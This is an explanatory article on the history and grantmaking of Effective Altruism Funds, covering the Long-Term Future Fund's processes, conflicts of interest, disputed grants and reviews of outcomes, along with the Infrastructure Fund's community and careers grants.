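# Effective Altruism Funds: pooled grantmaking for the long-term future and effective altruism infrastructure

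## What EA Funds is and who has run it since 2017

Effective Altruism Funds, or EA Funds, is a grantmaking body that pools donations into funds, each with its own cause. Appointed specialists decide which projects receive the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched EA Funds in 2017, stopped running it in 2020 and resumed in mid-2025. CEA also supports the effective altruism movement through events, local groups and courses. EA Funds today has funds for animal welfare, global health and development, effective altruism's own infrastructure, and advanced AI. The AI fund opened in August 2026, when the managers of the older Long-Term Future Fund closed it.

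Effective altruism is a movement, about fifteen years old, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can help others most, and then act on the answer. They compare causes as well as charities, so a donor may weigh malaria nets against campaigns for caged hens. Some members believe in longtermism, the view that making the future go well, above all by preventing human extinction, deserves very high priority because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Many longtermists worry most about AI. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

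### How money moves through a pooled fund

EA Funds began with four funds: global health and development, animal welfare, the far future (soon renamed the long-term future) and effective altruism community building. In *EA Funds beta launch*, Kerry Vaughan (2017) compared them to mutual funds. A donor with $1,000 might put $600 into animal welfare and $400 into the far future, pay once and get one tax receipt. The gift then belonged to CEA, which set it aside for the chosen funds. Each fund's manager looked for good projects and recommended grants, which CEA's trustees had to approve before the charity paid out any money.

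Grants follow much the same path now. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, an April 2025 announcement signed by Caleb, Zach and Oscar (the head of EA Funds, CEA's chief executive and CEA's chief of staff), says that fund managers recommend grants and CEA staff then check them for legal compliance and do due diligence on the recipient. CEA may spend donations to a fund only on that fund's grants. Managers therefore cannot pay out grants themselves, and donors cannot veto a grant or reclaim their money. Vaughan warned donors in 2017 that they would also have to trust CEA with unusual cases, such as a manager resigning and leaving money in the fund.

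### The 2017 launch

CEA proposed the idea on 8 February 2017 and opened the site at the end of the month, while its staff were attending Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies. The site was meant to divide the work of choosing charities between donors and specialists. A careful donor has to decide which problem matters most, which approaches to it work, which charities carry them out well, and which of those charities still need money. Vaughan thought donors should focus on the first question, where values differ, and leave the others to people who study them full-time and know what other funders are planning.

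The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) cited two existing schemes as signs of demand: the EA Giving Group, through which Nick Beckstead advised a large private donor and some smaller ones, and a donor lottery run by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. In a donor lottery, twenty people might each put in $5,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $100,000 goes. Each has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $5,000, but only the winner has to do the research. If a proper search takes fifty hours, the group spends fifty hours instead of a thousand, and the winner has a sum large enough to justify the effort. CEA later ran a donor lottery on the EA Funds platform.

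Three people managed the four funds. Elie Hassenfeld, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, ran the global health and development fund. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, ran the animal welfare fund. Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, ran the long-term future and community funds. The announcement disclosed that he was also a trustee of CEA, which could receive grants from the community fund.

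CEA said it had gone to these two organisations because it respected their charity evaluation most and because their staff knew which gaps Open Philanthropy was about to fill. Vaughan also argued that if a fund gave $10,000 to a group that Open Philanthropy was going to support anyway, and Open Philanthropy cut its own grant by $10,000 in response, the donor would in effect have added $10,000 to Open Philanthropy's budget. The gift would achieve whatever Open Philanthropy did with its last and least valuable dollar. Open Philanthropy's very tentative guess was that this last dollar did more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, in which case even the worst case for a donor to EA Funds was rather good.

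CEA itself pointed out a weakness in this argument within two months. Vaughan (2017), in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, conceded that Open Philanthropy would probably spend its last dollar decades later, which adds considerable risk that a gift to a GiveWell charity does not carry. The argument also did not show why a donor should expect better than the worst case. To support that expectation, Vaughan relied on the managers finding grants too small, too urgent or too odd for Open Philanthropy to make.

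CEA planned to run the trial for three months and judge it mainly by recurring donations and community feedback. By the April update, 403 donors had given $672,925, including $250,000 from one person, and CEA had already decided to continue. When CEA asked donors how likely their gift was to do more good than their usual giving, the average answer was 7.6 out of 10, but only 23 people answered, and all of them had already chosen to give.

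### Hoffman's criticism

The sharpest criticism came the same month from Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee. His *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) starts with what he calls a confidence game, in which someone gains other people's trust and uses it to gain more. He did not consider every such arrangement a fraud, and cited US Social Security as one that many people are glad to have. But he argued that bad programmes benefit most, because nobody checks whether old promises were kept before trusting new ones.

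Hoffman then turned to GiveWell, which predicted how much good a charity would do and checked that the charity had carried out its programme but, as far as he could tell, had not tested whether the predicted benefits arrived. It did track web traffic and money moved on its advice, which are measures of trust. His main example was VillageReach, a health logistics charity in Mozambique. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000 and later came to doubt the evidence, yet still counted the $2 million or more it had sent there as part of its impact. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and inherited its reputation, but paid for work whose results were harder to check. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and got a board seat with the grant. CEA was now asking ordinary donors to hand their money to Open Philanthropy's staff.

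Hoffman had been told that EA Funds answered a demand from donors, and he did not object to that. But Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) had recommended the funds to its members on 22 March, three weeks into the trial. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, was then part of CEA, and its website called the funds the highest-impact option for donors. Hoffman argued that, because of this promotion, the donation totals measured how far people believed CEA and could no longer show whether they had wanted such a product. He also thought the introductory material misled people by winning them over with measured results in global poverty, then sending them to a page where half the funds were left to Beckstead's personal discretion. He wanted CEA to argue for each fund directly and to appoint at least one manager from outside the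 circle, and suggested the development economist Chris Blattman.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one reader of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* argued that GiveWell had earned its credit by publishing its reasoning for anyone to judge. Hoffman replied that making an audit easy is different from having done one. The same reader saw little difference between "give to these charities" and "give to this fund", since both ask the donor to defer. Hoffman answered that a reader can dispute an argument for a charity on its merits, whereas a request for trust turns the discussion to who is asking. Another commenter objected to the demand for follow-up data, arguing that malaria rates change for many reasons, so a survey after a net distribution cannot overturn randomised trials. Hoffman doubted that an effect big enough to show up in trials would vanish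 in mass use.

Vaughan himself replied that CEA had made the case for Beckstead, with a list of past grants on the fund pages. Hoffman agreed that those pages were clear. Hoffman and at least one of his critics eventually found that they disagreed little about the funds, which he thought fine in principle, and that his real complaint was the marketing. CEA had largely conceded that point, as the April update lists the Giving What We Can pages among its mistakes. Years later, *Money can't buy the smile on a child's face* revived the argument and basically agreed with Hoffman. It again drew the reply that GiveWell's choices can be explained without assuming systematic self-delusion.

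Nobody answered the part of the criticism about results. It was too early to answer it for EA Funds in April 2017, when the Long-Term Future Fund had made only one grant.

### Slow payouts, 2017–2018

An earlier, simpler problem was that much of the money was not being paid out. Henry Stanley's *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (January 2018) listed what each fund was holding. The table compares his figures with the donations Vaughan had reported the previous April; the last column comes from a comment under Stanley's post.

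| Fund | Manager | Donated by April 2017 | Unspent, January 2018 | Unspent share of all gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | Hassenfeld | $311,562 | $497,957 | 49% |
| Animal welfare | Bollard | $161,824 | $75,109 | not given |
| Long-term future | Beckstead | $118,342 | $348,167 | 95% |
| Effective altruism community | Beckstead | $74,704 | $206,271 | 71% |

CEA was keeping all of this as cash. That April, in *How to improve EA Funds*, Stanley estimated the cost of the delay using a figure from effective altruist organisations, which had said they valued a donation in a year's time 12% less than one today. On the Long-Term Future Fund's January balance, that discount comes to roughly $42,000 a year.

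Hassenfeld held the most money, but he replied under Stanley's post that he planned to pay out whenever GiveWell allocated its own discretionary money, normally four times a year, and asked donors whether he should keep a reserve. Bollard was already making many small grants. Beckstead's two funds, by contrast, had made one grant each by the spring of 2018. One gave $14,838 in April 2017 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, and the other gave about $83,000 to a Swedish effective altruism group in a grant completed in January 2018. By July one fund held more than $1 million and the other nearly $600,000, partly because donors had been giving away cryptocurrency gains.

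Beckstead explained that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where the sums were larger, so he had put his time there. He was not reading unsolicited proposals from small new projects because he lacked time to vet them, and he feared that a badly chosen project might survive and crowd out a better one. He expected to make grants about once a year. The fund's web page had described his habit of backing newer organisations as "likely" to continue, and he later said that "may" would have been the better word.

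He emptied both funds on 15 August 2018. EA Funds' payout report, *July 2018* (2018), lists $526,000 in grants from the community fund and long-term grants that add up to about $917,000. The largest sums went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group ($488,994), and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity ($393,939). The rest went to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and CEA itself. CEA received $218,598 from the two funds together, about 15% of the total. Donors who followed effective altruism could have named these recipients themselves, and several people complained that this was not why they had delegated the decision.

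The delay is hard to blame on Beckstead alone. Vaughan had chosen Open Philanthropy staff partly because they could spend very little extra time on the funds if donations turned out small. Beckstead spent little time on his funds, which then grew. CEA had also paused active work on the platform in early 2018. In August, it admitted that fund managers had not always found the easy additional grants that the case for launching the funds had assumed.

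### Committees replace single managers

Beckstead had told CEA in April 2018 that he was interested in stepping down. That autumn, *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* (2018) named committees to run three of the four funds. Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur, chaired a team of five for the Long-Term Future Fund. Luke Ding, an early donor to CEA, chaired another team of five for the community fund, which was then renamed the EA Meta Fund and later became the EA Infrastructure Fund. Bollard stayed on at the animal welfare fund with three colleagues, and Beckstead became an adviser to his two old funds.

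CEA expected committees to have more time than a single manager to find and vet grants and to write up their reasons. It also wanted a wider range of views and contacts, and a way for more people to learn grantmaking. The committees would make grants on a fixed schedule, in November, February and June. Hassenfeld continued to run the global fund alone, as what CEA called "something of a control group". It was an imperfect control, since his fund also had a different cause and the support of GiveWell's research staff. CEA thought the biggest risk was that teams would fail to agree, and it let each one devise its own voting method.

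The Long-Term Future Fund's new team granted $95,500 to four recipients in its first round but ran out of time to assess many promising applications, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018). In the next round, described in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the team granted $875,150 to 21 recipients, after an unexpected gift of about $715,000. It was now funding many more people than Beckstead had.

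### Out of CEA and back in

EA Funds says it began operating independently of CEA at the end of 2020. Caleb and colleagues, who were not there at the time, understand that both sides wanted a narrower focus, partly to avoid repeating earlier mistakes in running the funds and communicating about them. Jonas Vollmer led the separate project. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere, 2021) announced new committees for three funds after a private appointment round, with Vollmer as interim chair of the infrastructure fund. Caleb Parikh later succeeded Vollmer as head of EA Funds.

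CEA had built the donation platform to take tax-deductible gifts in the UK and the US, both for the four funds and for individual charities. The platform eventually passed to Giving What We Can, so donors could give to EA Funds through that organisation's website. Many still gave this way at the time of the merger.

After EA Funds became independent of CEA, both projects were still legally part of the same two charities, one British and one American. These charities were also called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2022 and have since used the name Effective Ventures. They employed the staff, held the money and paid the grants for a group of projects. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025 records that the British trustees decided in November 2023 that every project should move to its own legal entity, and that they expected the charity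 to wind down afterwards. 80,000 Hours and several other projects had left by the spring of 2025.

EA Funds could have left on its own, but Caleb and colleagues judged that it was most likely to survive inside CEA. It had an annual turnover of at least $10 million and made grants across several countries with two full-time employees and some part-time contractors, while CEA had its own finance, legal and operations staff. Leaving together also meant setting up one group of legal entities instead of two. They hoped to hire full-time grantmakers and to raise more from individual donors through CEA's events and networks. Open Philanthropy would continue to pay much of the running costs but would not fund any of the grants.

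CEA's rivals might well seek money for a competing conference or a critical research project from the infrastructure fund, which CEA would now run. Caleb and colleagues raised this concern themselves and granted that it was in tension with their aim of more varied funding for effective altruism. They also wrote that they could not entirely rule out a bias towards CEA among the grantmakers. They answered that the shared goal is to improve the world, not to shield CEA's programmes from competition or criticism, and that they would welcome other funders. This is a statement of intent, and the announcement named no outside reviewer for such applications. The promise that EA Funds will not pay CEA's operating costs is a firmer safeguard, and Beckstead's funds had no such limit.

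The merger took effect on 1 July 2025, though not in the form the two sides had planned. Zach and Oscar (2026) wrote in a February progress report that CEA and EA Funds had become one organisation but were still inside Effective Ventures, and now hoped to leave in early to mid-2026. Loïc Watine, previously chief research and policy officer at the development research group Innovations for Poverty Action, had joined as director of EA Funds in January. After three months, his main conclusion was that each fund needs a full-time head. Only the Animal Welfare Fund, which had raised $9.9 million in 2025, had one. Zach and Oscar wrote that the other three were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire heads for them.

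## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose and explained its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants for new and speculative projects, often run by one person, which large funders rarely handle. It aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermist ideas. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. The fund's managers reported in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023) that it made about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022.

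The fund practised what effective altruists call hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in the April 2019 payout report from EA Funds that he expected the impact of projects to be very uneven, probably log-normal, with a handful accounting for most of the good. This seemed to him a reason to concentrate money on the best guesses, but he doubted he could tell in advance which projects belonged in the top group, and saw value in backing many kinds of work to find out. He rated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) very highly but was confused about how much to give it, and recommended only $50,000 because its finances were already solid.

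The fund deliberately used part-time managers who spent most of their working time on the kind of work they funded, such as AI safety research or running an organisation. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the August 2026 announcement that ended the fund, defends this choice by arguing that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work and rarely know any area deeply enough to back a good idea that others overlook. However, the part-time managers had little time for the fund, which led to most of the complaints about it.

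The payout reports list grants by recipient, so estimating the share that went to AI requires sorting them by hand. A grant counts as AI work here if its stated purpose or write-up is about making AI safe, governing it or forecasting it. AI work received 12 of 21 grants and 44% of the money in April 2019, and 15 of 27 grants and 62% of the money in the round described in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). The rest went to pandemic research, forecasting, training in reasoning and similar work. The fund spent only $1.4 million in 2020, so most of its $35 million went out later, when its focus was mostly AI risk, according to its managers. AI work's share of the fund's lifetime spending is therefore very likely above half.

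### From application to payment

Habryka described the April 2019 process in the comments under his forum version of the report, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). The five managers and two advisers scored almost 100 applications from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet, mostly independently, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video calls about every application that at least one person liked, and agreed who would interview the applicant or contact references. Scores changed a good deal after these calls. Almost every successful application ended with at least two strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

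Some managers disliked this method because it favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good but nobody was enthusiastic about. Halfway through the month, the team tried another. Each manager could allocate 15% of the budget alone, unless a colleague vetoed the grant, and could propose how to spend a further 45%. The team added up these proposals until the money ran out. The new method added one grant and removed one. The voting rule seems to have mattered less than who was voting, though by then the same people had already discussed the applications at length.

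By 2021 the fund had three regular managers, and it invited three guests to serve for one round under close supervision. One of the guests, Evan Hubinger of MIRI, had been working with an applicant, Adam Shimi, since mid-2020. Shimi wanted $60,000 for a year of independent AI safety research, and part of the case for the grant was that Hubinger would mentor him for about an hour a week. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion, which the fund disclosed at the start of its write-up of the grant.

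The 2019 team had been looser about conflicts of interest. Habryka was the main advocate for a $20,000 grant to a researcher who lived in the same shared house. He also wrote the case for the round's largest grant, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which technically employed him because it handled operations for LessWrong. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for a man he had founded a company with. The report discloses all three relationships, so donors could discount the recommendations accordingly, but the managers with conflicts still argued for the grants, which recusal would have prevented.

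After the managers agreed on the grants, CEA checked and paid each one. It declined one of the April 2019 recommendations because it did not meet the legal requirements for paying individuals, and later declined a revised version as outside the fund's scope, so a private donor paid instead. Habryka estimated that CEA's administration cost around $2,000 per grant, and the fund did not consider requests below $10,000 at the time. One reader objected that a $5,000 grant might easily do enough good to justify the overhead, and that a fixed minimum encourages applicants to ask for too much. The fund had dropped the minimum by May 2021, when its smallest grant was $2,491. Legal problems continued, and the 2026 announcement says that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time, and that its author had begun to avoid some of them to suit CEA.

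### Grants to individuals

Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science, asked for money to spend less time teaching and more on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He was trying to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to have too large an effect on its surroundings. Habryka doubted that this line of work would solve the main problems, but he recommended $30,000 because Turner had taught himself the background, published his ideas early and asked for criticism. Habryka added that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size, without support from researchers he trusted. The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in 2021.

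An upskilling grant pays a person's living costs while they study or retrain. The one in the April 2019 round gave $10,000 to someone who planned to work through textbooks and rebuild well-known algorithms from scratch before starting a PhD in machine learning. Habryka thought time for self-study could be very valuable early in a career, especially for people whom an ordinary academic path would push towards making AI more capable. This was probably the recommendation he felt least confident about, because he did not know the applicant well and had not had time to check their references in detail. He accepted less scrutiny because the grant was the smallest of the round and unlikely to do harm.

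Adam Gleave, one of the regular managers in 2021, assessed a request from an Oxford PhD student with a stipend of about $21,000 a year who wanted money for things like office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would buy between two and eight more productive hours a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, would narrowly favour paying $100, and leaned against $200, so his conclusion depended almost entirely on his guess about hours. He was also wary of funding whole PhDs, since strong candidates can usually get money elsewhere and the fund would mostly see those whom other funders had rejected. The largest grant of the round, $250,000, went to a PhD student who had five offers but could not apply for most British funding after Brexit.

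### The April 2019 round

Beckstead had explained little about his grants. Habryka, who wrote most of the April 2019 report, explained his at length and said he was giving the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even where more defensible ones existed. His entry on CFAR runs to several pages, many of them about why the grant might be a mistake. All of CFAR's founding staff had left, and the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops that he valued most. He recommended the grant largely because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and might have had to lay off staff without the money.

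The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to medallists at two mathematics olympiads. The book is a fan novel of about 2,000 pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Habryka wrote that a substantial number of leading people in the movement had joined after reading it, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. He also argued that olympiad students were exceptionally able and had not yet settled on a career. He did not know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, or his team, and called this the weakest part of the argument.

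One critic replied that effective altruism is supposed to rest on evidence, and that the report contained none that this was among the best ways to spend $28,000. The critic argued that the novel, at about $43 a set, cost much more than books about effective altruism, that a talk by Peter Singer is free online, and that mathematics olympiad winners can presumably reason already. The critic also understood that Yagudin's group had promised the books before it had the money, and thought a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in the movement. Others worried about bad publicity, or expected the size of the gift to put students off.

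Yagudin said he had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. They had read the novel and wanted it as a prize, which would probably not have been true of a book about effective altruism. Habryka added that he was not trying to recruit anyone, and thought it would be wrong to press school students to join a movement. He wanted them to think more clearly about the long-term future, and teaching olympiad students had convinced him that they did not already have the skills to do so. He was not sure, but guessed that a short extract with a link to the rest would lose more readers than four heavy volumes would.

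These answers explain why this book was chosen, but they don't settle the question of evidence. Habryka had counted people who read the novel and then joined the movement, but that count leaves out the many who read it and did nothing. Another commenter cited a finding that gold medallists at the international olympiad are fifty times more likely than PhD graduates of top American programmes to win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. That supports the choice of audience, but not the claim that a novel would change what they do. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided whether to.

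The dispute was partly about what donors could expect. The critic thought CEA should not recommend the funds to newcomers by default while using them for risky grants. Habryka pointed out that the first reason for not donating listed on the fund's web page was a preference for established organisations. He acknowledged that this was not quite a warning about risky grants, but thought donors could tell from it that the fund would support early-stage projects without a strong track record. He also argued that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe is best, even when they cannot fully convey their reasons to outsiders, and then explain as much as they can.

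A more favourable reader estimated that neither ordinary donors nor Open Philanthropy would have found 20 of the 23 recommendations, which accounted for 73% of the money. The reader simply assumed this of every recipient except MIRI, CFAR and Ought, an AI research non-profit. Still, the recommendations were a real change from Beckstead's 2018 grants.

### Who gets noticed

Habryka admitted that he had rejected some promising plans because he did not have time to assess the applicants, and that this favoured people the team had already met. Several readers found this worrying, and one suggested judging proposals blind. Habryka replied that a stranger's application needs five to ten extra hours of interviews and reference checks, and that without them he would expect the average grant to do harm. Doing this for every serious applicant would have taken about two people working full-time for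 the month.

Habryka also thought critics exaggerated the role of friendship. He had never dealt directly with the recipients of about six of the 14 grants he had written up, and CEA had picked managers whose networks did not overlap. The managers looked for a recommendation from someone they trusted or a record of good judgement in public discussion. This is fairer than requiring applicants to know a manager, but it still shuts out able people who have never posted on the relevant websites. A reader proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on a permanent secretariat, and Habryka was already considering part-time help with evaluations.

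### What the reports gave and what they cost

One reader found the April 2019 report more informative than a typical GiveWell report, and others said it had raised their opinion of the fund. Habryka also offered public feedback to any applicant he had rejected who asked for it. Jeffrey Ladish, who wanted to study how civilisation might recover from a collapse, received a list of questions whose answers would change Habryka's mind. Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject, concluded that governments were better placed than individuals to help with rebuilding, and moved on to other risks.

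The exchange also had drawbacks. The post drew more than 180 comments, some of them rude, and Habryka answered a large share without pay. One commenter feared that good people would refuse to become fund managers if openness drew this kind of response. Grantees had to watch strangers argue about whether they deserved the money. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, asked for feedback and got a public reply that mentioned bad experiences with some of its team.

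The fund did not keep up this level of detail. Habryka's report on the November 2019 round, *Long-Term Future Fund*, gave only short explanations because the managers had run out of time, and promised longer ones within weeks. They had still not appeared when he wrote his part of EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020). He blamed the pandemic, and said he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add. The forum version of that report came out in September. In 2021 some entries were long again, but the managers now showed each one to the grantee before publishing it. Two recipients in that round were anonymous, and the fund could refer applicants who wanted no publicity to private donors. Bergal, by then the fund's chair, later announced that public reports had become optional for grantees. A public database still lists grants, but it does not replace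 the kind of reasoning that had let readers argue with Habryka.

### How the grants turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants at least two years after it made them. He compared what he could find about each project with what the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
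| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

By this count, 11 of 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the 41% of the money that went to these grants. The six grants with unknown outcomes matter more than this discrepancy. The 48% figure counts them all as failures, and if all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere at first took a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

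He assessed the grants by quickly searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He published only two of the individual assessments, to spare grantees embarrassment, so readers cannot check most of his verdicts. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who came up with the idea for the review, had received money in both rounds and had just served as a guest manager, so the review was less independent than it might look.

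One published case is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In 2019, a commenter mocked the grant as money for unsuccessful YouTube videos. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors.

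Sempere found the overall result a little disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A reader wondered instead whether so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious. The review does not show which of them was right. Under hits-based giving, one extraordinary grant could justify all the others, and the category "more successful than expected" does not distinguish a project that did twice as well as hoped from one that did a hundred times as well. Sempere's more useful finding was that people who had already done similar work performed much better. A fund that acts on this will have fewer failures, but it will also favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid until someone notices them.

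There was little other outside scrutiny. The forum writer Larks discussed the fund's change of management in the 2018 edition of a yearly comparison of AI safety charities. Giving What We Can evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations on global catastrophic risks, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it declined to extend that judgement to the Transformative AI Fund, whose team and scope are different. The outgoing managers retired the old name because, they said, its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so they would presumably agree.

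### Bergal's time as chair

Asya Bergal was a volunteer manager in 2020 and chaired the fund from early 2021 until 2023, while also working at Open Philanthropy. The fund's grants grew from $1.4 million in 2020 to about $10 million in 2022, and it tried out new people as guest managers. When she stepped down, Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund now operated. In 2019, readers had known the scoring scale, the voting rules and which manager shared a house with a grantee.

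Bergal also described persistent trouble in hiring managers, especially for technical AI safety, because the people the fund wanted would rather do their own research. She partly blamed herself, saying she had not been very good at persuading them to join because she was not convinced that people doing good work should take on grantmaking as well, although the fund's design relied on such people giving it some of their time. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, had the same difficulty, and wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that he expected the chairs of both this fund and the infrastructure fund to be hard to replace. One reader suggested advertising the jobs publicly and giving the simpler parts of an evaluation to people with less experience.

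The shortage of managers also slowed replies. As early as 2019, an applicant who had asked for public feedback received two apologies for the delay before getting an answer. In a comment on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, someone apparently on the EA Funds staff conceded that evaluations were still slower than they would like, though broadly faster than at comparable funds.

Follow-up on past grants was also limited. Habryka said in 2019 that proper follow-up would take the managers too much time, and that he would look closely at results when people applied again. Four of the 21 recipients from April 2019 appear again in the May 2021 report, including Turner and the organisers of a training camp for AI safety researchers. But people whose projects have gone badly are the least likely to reapply, so this method mostly checks successful projects.

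## The infrastructure, animal welfare and global health funds

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) worked much like the Long-Term Future Fund, with part-time managers and many small grants. It pays for "meta" work, which aims to bring more people, money or knowledge to a cause instead of serving it directly. An example is running a website that persuades people to pay for malaria nets, as opposed to handing out the nets. The fund's web page, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, argues that meta work can multiply the impact of direct work. It also warns that some donors may prefer to help others with as little ambiguity as possible.

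A grant described in *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) shows where the ambiguity comes from. The fund paid $21,800 to print and ship about 4,000 free copies of Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* in Australia. The charity of the same name reported moving about $23 million to its recommended charities in 2021 on a budget of $1.3 million. Tom Barnes, an assistant fund manager, guessed that each dollar the charity spent brought in about $16 that people would not otherwise have given, so the grant might raise $350,000. He also thought the recommended charities were a quarter to a third as cost-effective as GiveWell's, so each dollar of the grant was worth about four dollars given to GiveWell's charities. Some managers later decided that the $16 estimate was too optimistic, but they still thought the grant was worth making. The estimate also applies the charity's average return to one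 extra print run, which could have done much better or worse.

### From community fund to infrastructure fund

The EA Community Fund, which Beckstead had run alone, became the EA Meta Fund in 2018 under Luke Ding's five-person committee. One donor complained in a comment on *Changes to EA Funds management teams June 2019* (2019) that the fund seemed to add new staff more often than it made grants, though only one of the five members had left. By early 2021 the fund had its present name and another new committee, which included Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and Michelle Hutchinson.

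The new committee received 79 applications in its first round, twice as many as in the round before, according to a donation appeal from that time. *EA Infrastructure Fund* (Vollmer, Daniel and colleagues, 2021) reported 26 grants worth $1,221,178. They included $88,557 for a doctoral thesis on longtermism and $100,000 for a British organisation working on catastrophic risks. Readers asked whether these two grants belonged in the Long-Term Future Fund. One manager defended both but agreed that the fund needed a clearer scope.

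### Daniel's 2021 round

Daniel then became chair. In their report for May to August 2021, also titled *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2021), Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues listed 42 grants worth $1,700,346. They had accepted 71% of the applications they evaluated, which they admitted seemed high. After a quick review, they tentatively concluded that their decisions were broadly right. The executive director of EA Funds spot-checked the grants and thought very few fell below the bar.

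The managers kept their explanations shorter than in the previous round because writing them took time away from grantmaking. That spring, Daniel had written about a thousand words on a $25,000 grant for a children's book about human progress. His new entry on a $120,000 grant for a network of management consultants described the network without arguing for the grant.

Other entries still included reasons. The largest single grant, $239,200, went to Effective Thesis, which helps students find supervisors and choose research topics that could do a lot of good. The grant paid for the equivalent of three full-time staff for a year. Michael Aird, a guest manager, considered the group's work so far "decent but not amazing", but recommended the grant because the need seemed real, the plans seemed good and the group had a reasonable record for its small budget. Aird said further funding would depend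 on progress. One reader liked the idea but was surprised by the grant and wondered how well such a service would work on a larger scale.

Daniel and colleagues also suspected that more applications for very good projects would help the fund more than extra time to read the applications it already had.

### Groups and careers

From May 2021 the fund also paid people to organise effective altruism groups in places that CEA's Community Building Grants programme did not cover. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these grants, from $750 for a rationality group in Chicago to $60,000 for an organiser to spend six months building up the groups at Harvard and MIT. Another $174,000 went to the Global Challenges Project, which advised student organisers and managed some groups itself. A new group at Georgia Tech, which received $8,760, enrolled 34 people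 in its introductory course that autumn and drew 145 applications for its spring programmes. Emma Williamson, the assistant manager who handled many of these requests, took this as a sign of hard work, but noted that numbers are not always a good measure of community building.

In August 2022 the EAIF stopped accepting applications from most university groups and referred them to Open Philanthropy instead. The managers thought student organisers had an outsized influence on the movement's culture, and that a funder with more time for strategy should choose which ones to support. Open Philanthropy was also a little stricter, accepting about 68% of such applications, compared with just under 85% at the EAIF. The managers acknowledged that having one funder make more of the decisions makes correlated mistakes more likely.

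Several grants helped people move into AI safety or related work. Cambridge Effective Altruism received $200,000 for offices, staff and course facilitators, partly because Shlegeris thought its AGI Safety Fundamentals course, an introduction to the risks of advanced AI, had been very valuable. An earlier grant of $50,450 paid for ten people to spend eight weeks in Cambridge researching threats to humanity's survival. Two engineers received $50,000 to build and run a computing cluster for AI safety researchers.

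The EU Tech Policy Fellowship received $114,411, mostly to pay eight graduates while they worked at European think tanks. Hutchinson was encouraged that three of the five people in the previous group already had permanent jobs in EU policy, though five is a small group and able graduates might have found such jobs anyway. Some managers worried that the programme would draw people away from American policy, where they might have more influence.

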